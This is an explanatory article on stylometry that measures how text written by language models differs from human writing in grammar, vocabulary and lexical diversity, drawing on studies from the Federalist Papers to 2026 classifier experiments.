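# Measurable differences between human writing and text written by language models

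## What is compared and how writing style is measured

A language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their prose is fluent and often hard to tell from a person's, but counting can reveal differences that a reader may miss. For example, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues found in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o used the word "tapestry" about 155 times as often as people did. Stylometry is the use of such counts to measure writing style. A feature is anything countable in a text, such as the number of passives per 1,000 words or the share of words that are distinct.

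### How a language model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word.

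Always taking the most probable token gives generic and repetitive prose. Drawing from the full list produces an odd word fairly often, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. The usual compromise is to adjust the sampling temperature, a number by which the program divides every score before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.27, close to the 0.25 it would have if all four words were equally likely.

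Temperature affects measurements of a model's style, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, answer the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A simple statistical program distinguished its texts from human ones 82.2%, 80.7% and 79.5% of the time, respectively.

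A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it from the web. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model with further training to answer requests. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on pairs of responses that people or automated systems have rated. (Jurafsky and Martin treat the rating stage separately, as "preference alignment"; here "instruction-tuned" covers both.) Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show which stage of training a stylistic habit comes from. This is only possible when a company releases both versions, so Reinhart and colleagues could make the comparison for Meta's Llama 3 but not for GPT-4o.

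### Stylometry before language models: the Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published *The Federalist* anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians could not agree whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of the 77 essays that ran in newspapers. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the question and published a summary in 1963 and a full book in 1964.

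Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) reports an earlier count that found average sentence lengths of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison, with standard deviations of 19.2 and 20.3 words. Topic words did not help either, because how often an author writes "war" depends on whether the essay is about armies or voting.

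Mosteller and Wallace succeeded with function words, which are the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that an author needs whatever the subject. Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. But an essay can easily lack any one telltale word, so they pooled 30 words, most of them weak evidence individually. In their example, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times. Four uses in a 2,000-word essay are then about ten times as probable if Madison wrote it as if Hamilton did. Each word gives such a ratio, and the ratios can be multiplied if the words occur independently of one another. That was roughly true here, and Mosteller and Wallace adjusted for the remaining dependence. The results favored Madison as the author of all 12 essays, with the weakest odds, 80 to 1 after their corrections, for No. 55.

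In a simpler version of the analysis, they chose and weighted their words using about half of the essays of known authorship, then tested the result on the other half. The two men's average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first half but only 4.5 apart on the second, because features usually separate the texts they were chosen from better than they separate new ones.

Nerbonne (2007) points out in *The Exact Analysis of Text* that later researchers continued to use frequent words and to pool weak evidence. Researchers still use function words, though there is no agreed list of them. According to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), researchers commonly just take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in a body of literature.

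Studies of language models draw on a wider set of features. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Kind of feature | Example | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Share of long words | Words of more than six letters ÷ all words |
| Grammatical | Passive rate | Passive verbs per 1,000 words |
| Punctuation | Punctuation share | Punctuation marks ÷ all characters |
| Readability | Gunning Fog index | 0.4 × (average sentence length + percentage of words with three or more syllables) |
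| Information-theoretic | Word entropy | How evenly a text spreads its use over its different words |
| Affective | Emotion-word rate | Words on a list of emotional words, per 1,000 words |

The Gunning Fog index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. Text that averages 20 words per sentence, with 10% long words, scores 0.4 × (20 + 10) = 12. Counting commas is reliable, but counting passives requires a program that parses sentences and sometimes makes mistakes. Reinhart and colleagues use 66 mostly grammatical features that the linguist Douglas Biber devised. Affective counts are the least reliable, because someone first has to decide which words or passages express an emotion.

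### Three ways to build a comparison

Hamilton and Madison wrote for the same readers, in the same months, on the same subject. Researchers who compare human and model writing have to create a similar match by building a parallel corpus, a collection in which human and model texts answer the same prompt or continue the same opening.

Reinhart and colleagues had models continue human texts. They took 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and cut two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each. They gave the first chunk to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3), asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's second chunk. This method fixes the topic and genre and gives the model a sample of the author's voice. It also suits base models, which are trained only to continue text. But it doesn't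 show how a model writes without 500 words of human prose in the prompt, which is how most people use one. Some models also refused or wrote too little, so only 8,290 of the 12,000 texts had usable output from all six. If models refuse violent or sexual passages more often than others, the remaining texts contain less of that material than the original set.

Another option is to give the model only a title. Shan and colleagues asked for a Wikipedia article titled "Nevadaplano", of at least 250 words, to compare with human-written Wikipedia articles. The prompt sets the subject and genre without supplying a human draft that could influence the style. But the human authors had sources to work from, so if the model's article is vaguer, the cause may be its style or just a lack of information. The example prompt that Shan and colleagues print for scientific abstracts, however, includes the original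 abstract and asks for a rephrasing, which is closer to paraphrase than to writing from a title.

In the third design, people and models answer the same prompt. Shan and colleagues did this with story ideas from a Reddit forum where users post fiction in reply. The design leaves open who the people were and how hard they tried. In this case, the human stories were the top-voted replies, while the model stories were unselected. The instructions can also differ. For a set of Reddit questions, the models were told to write more than 200 words and to use a particular voice, in one example that of a 10-year-old child. People replying on Reddit had no such instructions.

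These designs usually compare hundreds or thousands of human authors with a single language model. This has little effect on comparisons of averages but a large effect on comparisons of variety.

### Averages and spread

A mean shift is a difference between the average value of a feature in human texts and its average value in model texts. Spread is how much texts from the same source vary on that feature. The invented numbers below give the average sentence length, in words, of five texts from each of two sources.

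| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Source B | 9 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 34 | 20 | 8.7 |

The two sources have the same mean, but anyone who read all ten texts could tell them apart because source A's texts vary less. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread. If A were a model and B a comparable group of people, A would show uniformity, meaning that the model's texts vary less than the human texts. The group has to be comparable because five texts by one careful journalist might vary as little as source A's.

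The complaint that model texts "all sound the same" can mean that their average style differs from that of human writing, or that they vary less from one another than human texts do. A model might overuse one construction everywhere and still vary as much as people do in other ways, or it might match the human average on every feature and never stray far from it.

### Effect size, accuracy and similarity

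A difference of three words per sentence could be large or trivial, depending on how much texts vary in sentence length. Cohen's d, the most common effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. If people average 20 words per sentence, a model averages 23, and the standard deviation is 6 for both, then d = (23 − 20) / 6 = 0.5. For sources A and B above, d is zero because it measures only the difference between averages, not a difference in spread.

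In a parallel corpus, each model text has a matching human text, so researchers often calculate the difference within each pair, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Reinhart and colleagues report a paired d of 1.38 for GPT-4o's use of present participial clauses (as in "leaning on his agility"). If the differences followed a bell curve, the model's text would contain more of these clauses than the matching human text in about 92 pairs out of 100. Paired and unpaired d values have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable.

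Classifier accuracy is a single number for how well many features together distinguish human text from model text. Researchers train a program on texts whose source they know, then have it guess the source of texts held back from training. If it gets 90 of 100 human texts and 94 of 100 model texts right, its accuracy is 184/200, or 92%. Shan and colleagues trained on 80% of their texts and tested on the remaining 20%. With 14 features, they got 91.74% across eight models from 2024 and 2025, where guessing would give 50%. But accuracy depends heavily on the model. It was 99.09% for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, and 79.45% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

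Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without the chance level. Reinhart and colleagues report 66% accuracy for a program that chose among seven sources, where guessing gives 14%. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it labeled only 4.2% of model texts as human. High accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of writing. The same researchers also had classifiers that were each trained to tell one model's text from human writing. When they tested these on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on Llama base models did no better than chance.

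High accuracy also does not make a classifier safe for accusing individuals. Suppose the 92% program above classifies 1,000 texts, of which a model wrote 50. It correctly flags 47 of those but also flags 95 of the 950 human texts, so two thirds of the texts it flags were written by people.

Embeddings allow texts to be compared without hand-picked features. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that a neural network computes for a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction. It is the sum of their position-by-position products divided by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), the products add up to 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, each length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the similarity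 is 8/9, or 0.89. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Most embeddings capture topic along with style, so two essays on the same question will score high whoever wrote them. The score is therefore weak evidence of uniformity unless it is compared with a human baseline on the same prompts.

### Type-token ratio and entropy

The simplest measure of lexical diversity, or how varied a text's words are, is the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. "The dog barked and the cat ran away" has eight words, seven of them distinct, so its ratio is 7/8 = 0.875. The ratio depends on what counts as a token. Shan and colleagues include punctuation marks, so the same sentence with a full stop at the end would score 8/9.

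Shannon entropy measures how evenly a text uses its different words. The formula is H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the word w's share of the text. In the example, "the" has a share of 2/8 and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. Each of the other six words has a share of 1/8 and contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The total is 0.5 + 6 × 0.375 = 2.75 bits. Eight different words would give 3 bits, and the same word eight times would give 0.

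A well-known flaw of the type-token ratio is that it falls as a text gets longer, even if the writer's habits stay the same. A writer soon has to reuse "the" and "of", and has fewer unused words left for the subject. Heaps' law describes the pattern as V = Kn^β, where V is the number of distinct words and n is the total number of words. For English, Virtual Labs' *Heap's Law* gives typical values of 10 to 100 for K and 0.4 to 0.6 for β. With K = 10 and β = 0.5, a text of 400 words has 200 distinct words, a ratio of 0.50, while a text of 1,600 words has 400, a ratio of 0.25.

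This can easily produce a false finding. With the same values, a 300-word answer scores 0.58 and a 600-word answer 0.41, so if a model simply writes shorter answers than people do, its vocabulary will look richer. The cleanest remedy is to cut all texts to the same length before counting. Shan and colleagues instead sorted their texts into four groups by length and trained a separate classifier on each. The type-token ratio was still the most useful feature in every group, which is decent evidence that length alone doesn't explain their result. When they also removed the word and sentence counts from the classifier, accuracy fell only from 91.74% to 90.98%. This is weaker evidence, because the type-token ratio itself still reflects length.

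## Grammar: which constructions models use more or less than people

A text's grammar depends more on the situation than on the subject. Friends on the phone say "I think" and "don't you?" whether they are discussing a wedding or a tax bill, while an official report on either contains few such phrases. Most studies of grammar in model text use features that Douglas Biber designed to measure this variation.

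### Biber's features and dimensions

In 1988 Biber counted 67 features in about 500 written texts, 87 transcripts of speech and a set of letters. He then applied factor analysis, a method for finding groups of features that rise and fall together across texts. A feature's loading, usually a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely the feature varies with its group.

The largest group has two opposite ends. In the loadings that the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* reprints, verbs of private thought such as "think" have 0.96, contractions 0.90 and second-person pronouns 0.86. At the other end are nouns (−0.80), word length (−0.58) and prepositions (−0.54). Biber named the two ends involved and informational production. Two invented sentences show the contrast:

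- Involved: "I don't think you'd like it, it's really noisy."
- Informational: "Noise levels in the central district exceed the recommended maximum."

The first has three contractions and no nouns in nine words. The second has four nouns in ten words and no pronouns.

Biber called each such group a dimension. To score a text on a dimension, researchers standardize its feature counts so that common and rare features are comparable, then combine them. Involved features raise the score and informational features lower it. Conversations score about 35, most fiction near 0, academic prose and news reports around −15, and official documents lowest.

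A text scores higher on the narrative dimension when it uses more past tense verbs and more of the pronouns "he", "she" and "they". The third dimension separates explicit reference ("the candidates who passed the May examination") from reference that depends on the situation ("him over there, just now"). The remaining dimensions in common use cover persuasion, abstract style and the kind of elaboration people produce while speaking.

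### GPT-4o and Llama 3

The table gives GPT-4o's results for five constructions in the parallel corpus that Reinhart and colleagues built from 12,000 human texts. The examples are invented.

| Construction | Example | GPT-4o's rate ÷ human rate | Paired d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Checking her watch*, she left. | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | The dog *that chased us* ran off. | 2.6 | 0.77 |
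| Nominalization (noun made from a verb or adjective) | The *development* of the town took years. | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | We bought *bread and cheese*. | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Agentless passive | The window *was broken*. | about 0.5 | not given here |

The name of the second feature is misleading because it suggests sentences like "That he lied surprised nobody". *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) counts the same feature and illustrates it with a relative clause, "the dog that bit me".

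GPT-4o uses both nominalizations and "that" clauses more than people do. The excess is larger for "that" clauses when measured as a ratio, but much larger for nominalizations when measured as an effect size. This is probably because nominalizations are common enough for the excess to appear in most 500-word texts, while the number of "that" clauses varies more from one text to the next.

Reinhart and colleagues describe the resulting style as noun-heavy and informationally dense. Biber's analysis, however, places participial clauses on the narrative dimension, and nominalizations and phrasal coordination on the explicit-reference dimension. Across genres, GPT-4o therefore combines a device typical of storytelling with devices typical of official prose, which may partly explain why its text can seem slightly wrong in all of them.

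In the study, the base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions shifted toward GPT-4o's style. Across all the tuned models, participial clauses appeared at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. The initial training texts alone therefore can't explain the shift. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3 70B was no closer to human style than Llama 3 8B.

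Base models still don't write exactly like people. Reinhart and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to distinguish its text from human text, and accuracy was typically 93% to 98%, even when the training and test texts came from different corpora. A simpler classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, did about as well on the tuned models but reached only about 75% on the Llama base models. So much of the difference between base-model and human text must be in combinations of features, such as two constructions that people rarely use together.

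Some habits were present before tuning, and some differed between models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini joined clauses with "and" less often than people, while all four versions of Llama 3 did so more often. The GPT-4o models used more downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", than people did, and the Llama 3 models used fewer.

On scientific abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from titles alone, the accuracy of classifiers trained on base models fell to chance. Classifiers trained on tuned models also lost accuracy but still did better than chance, although they had never encountered GPT-3.5. This is evidence that tuned models from different companies share some patterns. But the model, genre and prompt all changed at once in this test, so it can't show which of them caused most of the loss.

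### What a single "model" verdict means

The classifier that chose among all seven sources labeled 9.8% of human texts as a model's and 4.2% of model texts as human. These sound like low error rates. Suppose, though, that it judges 1,000 texts of which one in ten is a model's:

- Of the 100 model texts, it flags 95.8% as a model's, or 95.8 on average.
- Of the 900 human texts, it wrongly flags 9.8%, or 88.2.
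- The chance that a flagged text really is a model's is 95.8 / (95.8 + 88.2), or 52%.

If one text in ten is a model's, a "model" verdict is right only slightly more than half the time, while a "human" verdict is right 99.5% of the time. A "model" verdict would be right 91% of the time if half the texts were a model's, and 9% of the time if one in a hundred were.

The exact figure depends on the classifier's setup. This one was trained on six model texts for every human one, which probably made it label texts as model-written too often. A stricter threshold would mislabel fewer human texts but miss more model texts. Checking a second text by the same author is of limited help, because a person who naturally writes long noun phrases will cause the same error again.

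### How much depends on genre

Reinhart and colleagues gave every model a sample of human prose to imitate. Rallapalli and colleagues examined whether the same habits appear without a sample, using 467,985 texts from RAID, an existing collection whose prompts supply only a title and a genre. The texts come from people and from 11 models between GPT-2 and GPT-4, in eight genres: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. The model-written texts cover four decoding strategies, which either always take the most probable token or sample one at random, each with or without a penalty on repeated words.

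Nominalizations and "that" clauses were again among the five most overused features. Contractions were too, although they hardly fit a dense, formal style. The most underused features included "though" and "although", phrases like "the manner in which", and opening particles such as "well" and "anyway". These are rare even in human text, at roughly 0.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 words, so their absence from one text is little evidence that a model wrote it.

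Genre affected grammar more than the source did. Rallapalli and colleagues averaged the features for each combination of genre and source, then plotted the 96 averages on the two axes that captured the most variation. The points grouped by genre, so a model's recipes resembled human recipes more than they resembled the same model's poems. Within a genre, the choice of model usually mattered more than the decoding strategy, although GPT-2, MPT and Mistral were partial exceptions. Human text often grouped with text from base models, and text from chat models tended to group together.

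The single most useful feature for their classifier was the type-token ratio, even though its average was about the same for people and models. Human texts clustered narrowly around that average, and model texts were more spread out. This runs against the idea that model text is always the more uniform, but the comparison is a rough one. The model texts pool 11 systems and four decoding strategies, including old base models that can fall into loops, and the prompts set no length, which affects the ratio by itself. (The dispute over lexical diversity is about averages as well as spread, and belongs with vocabulary.)

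A model can adapt its writing to the genre, but less than people do. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) compares essays with encyclopedia entries. The human essays differed clearly from the human Wikipedia entries, but ChatGPT wrote both types of text largely in the style of Wikipedia.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, tested seven instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights: two each from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, plus Apertus 70B. They prompted the models with a description of the situation, such as the speakers' ages, relationship and conversation topics, rather than an opening to continue. They then measured the distance between the human and model texts across all 67 features at once, accounting for the features' spread and how they occur together. For comparison,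 they measured the distance between two random samples of human text.

In all five genres, every model differed more from people than one human sample differed from another. Conversation was especially hard for the models, and all seven wrote dialogue that was less involved than real speech. An earlier study by Sardinha found the same for conversation and news, according to Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025). Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually made only a small difference.

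One example is a story prompt about a Jeep in a rooftop office, for which Nieth and colleagues print one human opening and three by models. The human opening, which starts with a roommate's leftover pizza, has two adjectives before nouns and no nominalizations. The opening by Gemma 3 12B has ten such adjectives and two nominalizations. All three model openings contain present participial clauses, while the human one has none.

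### Shifts in English and Czech

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares 16 models on Biber's dimensions rather than on individual constructions. Each model continued the first 500 words of a text, and the researchers compared its continuation with what the author wrote next.

Human style also drifts within a text. In the English corpus, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower than the first parts on the involved–informational dimension, so the authors themselves became more informational as they went on. Milička and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each model's average shift by the standard error of the shift between the two human parts. A model's overall score combines these normalized shifts:

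B = √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²)

Here b₁ is the normalized shift on the first dimension, and so on. A model that shifted by 3 on one dimension, 4 on another and 0 on the rest would score 5.

Most models shifted English texts toward informational production, explicit reference and a less abstract style. They reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored best overall, with a shift comparable to the difference between the two human-written parts. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the study, also did well. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect.

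On the third dimension, Milička and colleagues list situation-dependent reference as the positive pole, but in Biber's loadings the positive pole is explicit reference. If their software kept Biber's signs, they may have read the shift backwards. However, the overuse of nominalizations and phrasal coordination found elsewhere supports the direction they report, since both load on the explicit end.

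Style depended on the instructions as well as the model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was very different from when it had a one-line prompt, and closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

For Czech, Milička and colleagues used a separate set of eight dimensions based on 137 features. The shifts were much larger than in English. The best score, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. Some models moved away from human style on all eight dimensions, while no model did so on all six English dimensions.

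The two scales differ because equal shifts on eight dimensions give a score about 15% higher than on six (√8 ÷ √6 ≈ 1.15), and the baselines come from different corpora. The base models that did best in English also failed to produce usable Czech. But these problems seem too small to explain the whole gap, because the best tuned model in Czech did about as badly as the worst in English. Milička and colleagues attribute the gap to the dominance of English in training, noting that it made up 93% of GPT-3's training data. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because they tested only one smaller language.

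### A conflict over news writing

In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of what Reinhart and colleagues found about participial clauses. They used the English Resource Grammar rather than Biber's features. This program works out the full structure of a sentence from explicit rules, so it can distinguish hundreds of constructions.

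The human texts were opening paragraphs from the *New York Times*, published between October 2023 and January 2024. Six models from 2023 (Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of the original LLaMA) wrote their own versions from the headline and the first three words. The table shows counts per 25,000 sentences.

| Construction | Example | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participial clause | *Having lost the vote*, he resigned. | 1,736 | 1,116 |
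| Coordinated nouns without an article | She, *author and critic*, declined. | 311 | 117 |
| Relative clause | the bill *that many opposed* | 4,929 | 6,721 |
| Question | *Who will pay?* | 268 | 428 |
| Sentence opening with a conjunction | *But the plan failed.* | 939 | 2,076 |

Journalists used about 1.6 times as many participial clauses as the models. Sentence length could explain part of the gap, since the human sentences were longer and had more room for extra clauses. Nieth and colleagues found that models overused these clauses in BBC-style news, so the news genre alone doesn't explain why the studies disagree. The most likely explanation is tuning. Meta released the original LLaMA as a base model, and in Reinhart and colleagues' study the tuned models were the ones that strongly overused these clauses.

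The evidence is weaker for differences in individual constructions than for a difference in their overall mix. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the most frequent constructions across their nine datasets, and no single difference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. However, the human texts used a more even mix of constructions (Shannon entropy of 3.34) than any model's texts did (3.22 to 3.28), and a test with random reshuffling confirmed the gap.

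Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 individual journalists. Any two journalists tended to differ from each other more than a journalist differed from a model, while the models differed little from one another. The result held when the researchers cut the model samples to a similar size. They suggest that a model writes like an average of many authors. An average can be fairly close to every author even when the authors are far from each other, so a text that is close to human style overall may still not resemble any particular person's writing.

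### Which differences recur, and in which models

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent models in these studies: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all from 2025. It also includes GPT-4o. Each model continued the same 1,227 academic articles. The researchers compared these continuations with statistics reports that students wrote before ChatGPT and with published articles by statisticians.

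The model texts had longer words, more present participles and more nominalizations than either human group. A classifier assigned 99.46% of held-out texts to the right group, but this figure overstates the effect of authorship. The students were writing up regression analyses for a course, while the models were continuing research articles from many fields, so the classifier could also rely on differences in genre.

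The table sets the findings for individual features side by side.

| Feature | More in model text | Exceptions and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | Reinhart and colleagues (tuned models), Rallapalli and colleagues, Nieth and colleagues, Colando and colleagues | Qwen 3 on stories |
| Present participial clauses | Reinhart and colleagues (tuned models), Nieth and colleagues | Qwen 3 on stories; less than people in Zamaraeva and colleagues |
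| Long words | Nieth and colleagues, Colando and colleagues | None in these two studies |
| Adjectives before nouns | Nieth and colleagues, Colando and colleagues | Qwen 3 on stories |
| "That" clauses as subject | Reinhart and colleagues (tuned models), Rallapalli and colleagues | Less than students in Colando and colleagues |
| Downtoners | GPT-4o | Less than people in Llama 3 and in all 11 RAID models |
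| Contractions | Rallapalli and colleagues | Less than students in Colando and colleagues |

The evidence is strongest for nominalizations, which models use more than people do. This excess appears with and without a human sample in the prompt, and in models from several companies. The evidence on participial clauses is nearly as strong for tuned models but doesn't extend to base models. For downtoners and contractions, results from one model or genre don't reliably predict results from another.

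Grammatical differences can also depend on the task. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific text paraphrased by models had more negations and adverbial clauses than the human-written originals, and fewer conjunctions and compounds. A paraphrase keeps much of the original's content and structure, so its grammar may differ from that of text a model writes from scratch.

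Human writing is changing too. Colando and colleagues found that present participles had risen by 0.93 standard deviations, and mean word length by 0.89, in student reports from 2024 and 2025 compared with reports from before ChatGPT. Some students were probably using the models. Researchers who use recent web pages or essays as their human baseline may therefore be including text written by models, which would make them underestimate the difference.

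None of these studies includes a model released in 2026. The three newest models are also the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and Colando and colleagues tested them only on academic prose. Milička and colleagues tested larger models from 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found that newer models did not necessarily match human style better. Current models probably still use more nominalizations than people do, but the figure of 5.3 for participial clauses is for GPT-4o in 2024 and may not apply to them, because companies can change such patterns whenever they retrain.

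## Vocabulary: favoured words and the dispute over lexical diversity

Researchers find the words and phrases a model overuses by dividing each one's rate in model text by its rate in comparable human text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compares two collections of 8 million tokens each, one written by people and one by a mix of unnamed models. "One of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the human ones, a ratio of 3.2.

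Ratios are unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs three times in a million words of model text and once in a million words of human text, the ratio is 3, but the difference could easily be chance. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* therefore adds a log-likelihood score:

LL = 2 × [a ln(a/E₁) + b ln(b/E₂)]

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two collections, and E₁ and E₂ are the counts expected if the word were equally frequent in both. For counts of 3 and 1 in collections of equal size, both expected counts are 2 and the score is 1.05, well below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. Counts of 300 and 100 have the same ratio but a score of 105.

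Topic can also distort the results. The same study compared language-technology papers from 2020 to 2022 with papers from mid-2023 to 2024. "Prompt" became more common and "embedding" less so, because the field had moved to new methods. "Utilize" and "subsequently" also became more common, which looks more like a change of style. To separate the effects of topic and style, the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo polish 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and checked which of these words it added.

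The words that models overuse depend on genre. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks words by their counts in 100,000 human and model continuations, and its ten most overused English words include "align", "crucial" and "revolutionize". The list is very different for fiction-like text. *Antislop* (2025) lists the 120 most overused words for each of 67 models, and "flickered" is on the list for 66 of them (98.5%). A phrase like "her voice barely above a whisper" is among the 40 most overused phrases for 68.7% of the models. "Containment" and "addendum" also rank high, probably because of the kind of story the models were asked to write, so these lists partly reflect the prompts.

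### How the favorites have changed

"Delve", "intricate" and "underscore" are the best-known favoured words from the early ChatGPT period. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward identified 21 such words whose increased use in scientific abstracts is probably due to language models. "Tapestry", favoured by GPT-4o, followed in 2024.

Recent models no longer seem to overuse "delve" and "tapestry", at least in everyday writing. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 112 tasks in email, essays, social posts and workplace chat. In all four kinds of writing, the typical model used these words no more often than people did. The tasks didn't include scientific abstracts or fiction, where the words may have lasted longer. Models still used the em dash more often than people did, at 0.5 to 26.7 times per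 1,000 words, depending on the model and type of writing, compared with a highest human rate of 0.04. But the human texts were old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, whose writers rarely typed the character, so the comparison overstates how much models differ from edited human prose.

The favoured words change with newer models. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek models favour "via" and "beyond" in the titles of scientific papers, but real titles did not contain these words significantly more often than predicted until 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures compare the model with its predecessor rather than with people. Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7%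 of the uses of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. The word became rarer after OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, then more common again with GPT-5.5, which never had it.

Some favoured words are common to many models, while others are specific to one family. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) counts how many poems contain a given word, regardless of how often the word is repeated within a poem. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of theirs, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. GPT-OSS-20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. A list of telltale words compiled for one model may therefore be of little use for another, or for the same company's next release.

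### More distinct words, used more evenly

A model can overuse a few words and still have a varied vocabulary overall. Researchers disagree about whether model text is more or less lexically diverse than human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* reports that studies "almost universally" found model text much less diverse. It cites seven such studies, five of them from 2023, and two that found the opposite.

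An August 2026 study by Shan and colleagues is a prominent exception. It compared 4,998 human texts with 39,916 texts by eight models from 2024 and 2025, in five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. The average type-token ratio of the model texts was two standard deviations above the human average, and their average entropy was one standard deviation above. If human scores followed a bell curve, the average model text would have a higher type-token ratio than about 98% of human texts, and higher entropy than about 84%.

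Both measures rose, which a difference in length alone would not usually cause, because longer texts tend to have lower type-token ratios but higher entropy.

Shan and colleagues then trained classifiers on 14 features:

- **Vocabulary:** type-token ratio, entropy, burstiness (how unevenly a text uses its different words), lexical density (the share of words that are not function words) and the share of long words
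- **Length and structure:** number of words, number of sentences, average sentence length and depth of grammatical nesting
- **Characters:** shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks
- **Readability:** the Gunning Fog and Linsear Write indexes

The classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability that a model wrote the text. Within individual domains, its accuracy ranged from 92.57% to 95.83%. The table shows the results for each model, with all five domains pooled.

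| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 99.09% | 72B | 92.47% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 98.15% | 27B | 98.11% |
| Llama 3 | 8B (version 3.1) | 97.78% | 70B (version 3.3) | 95.38% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 98.77% | 120B | 79.45% |

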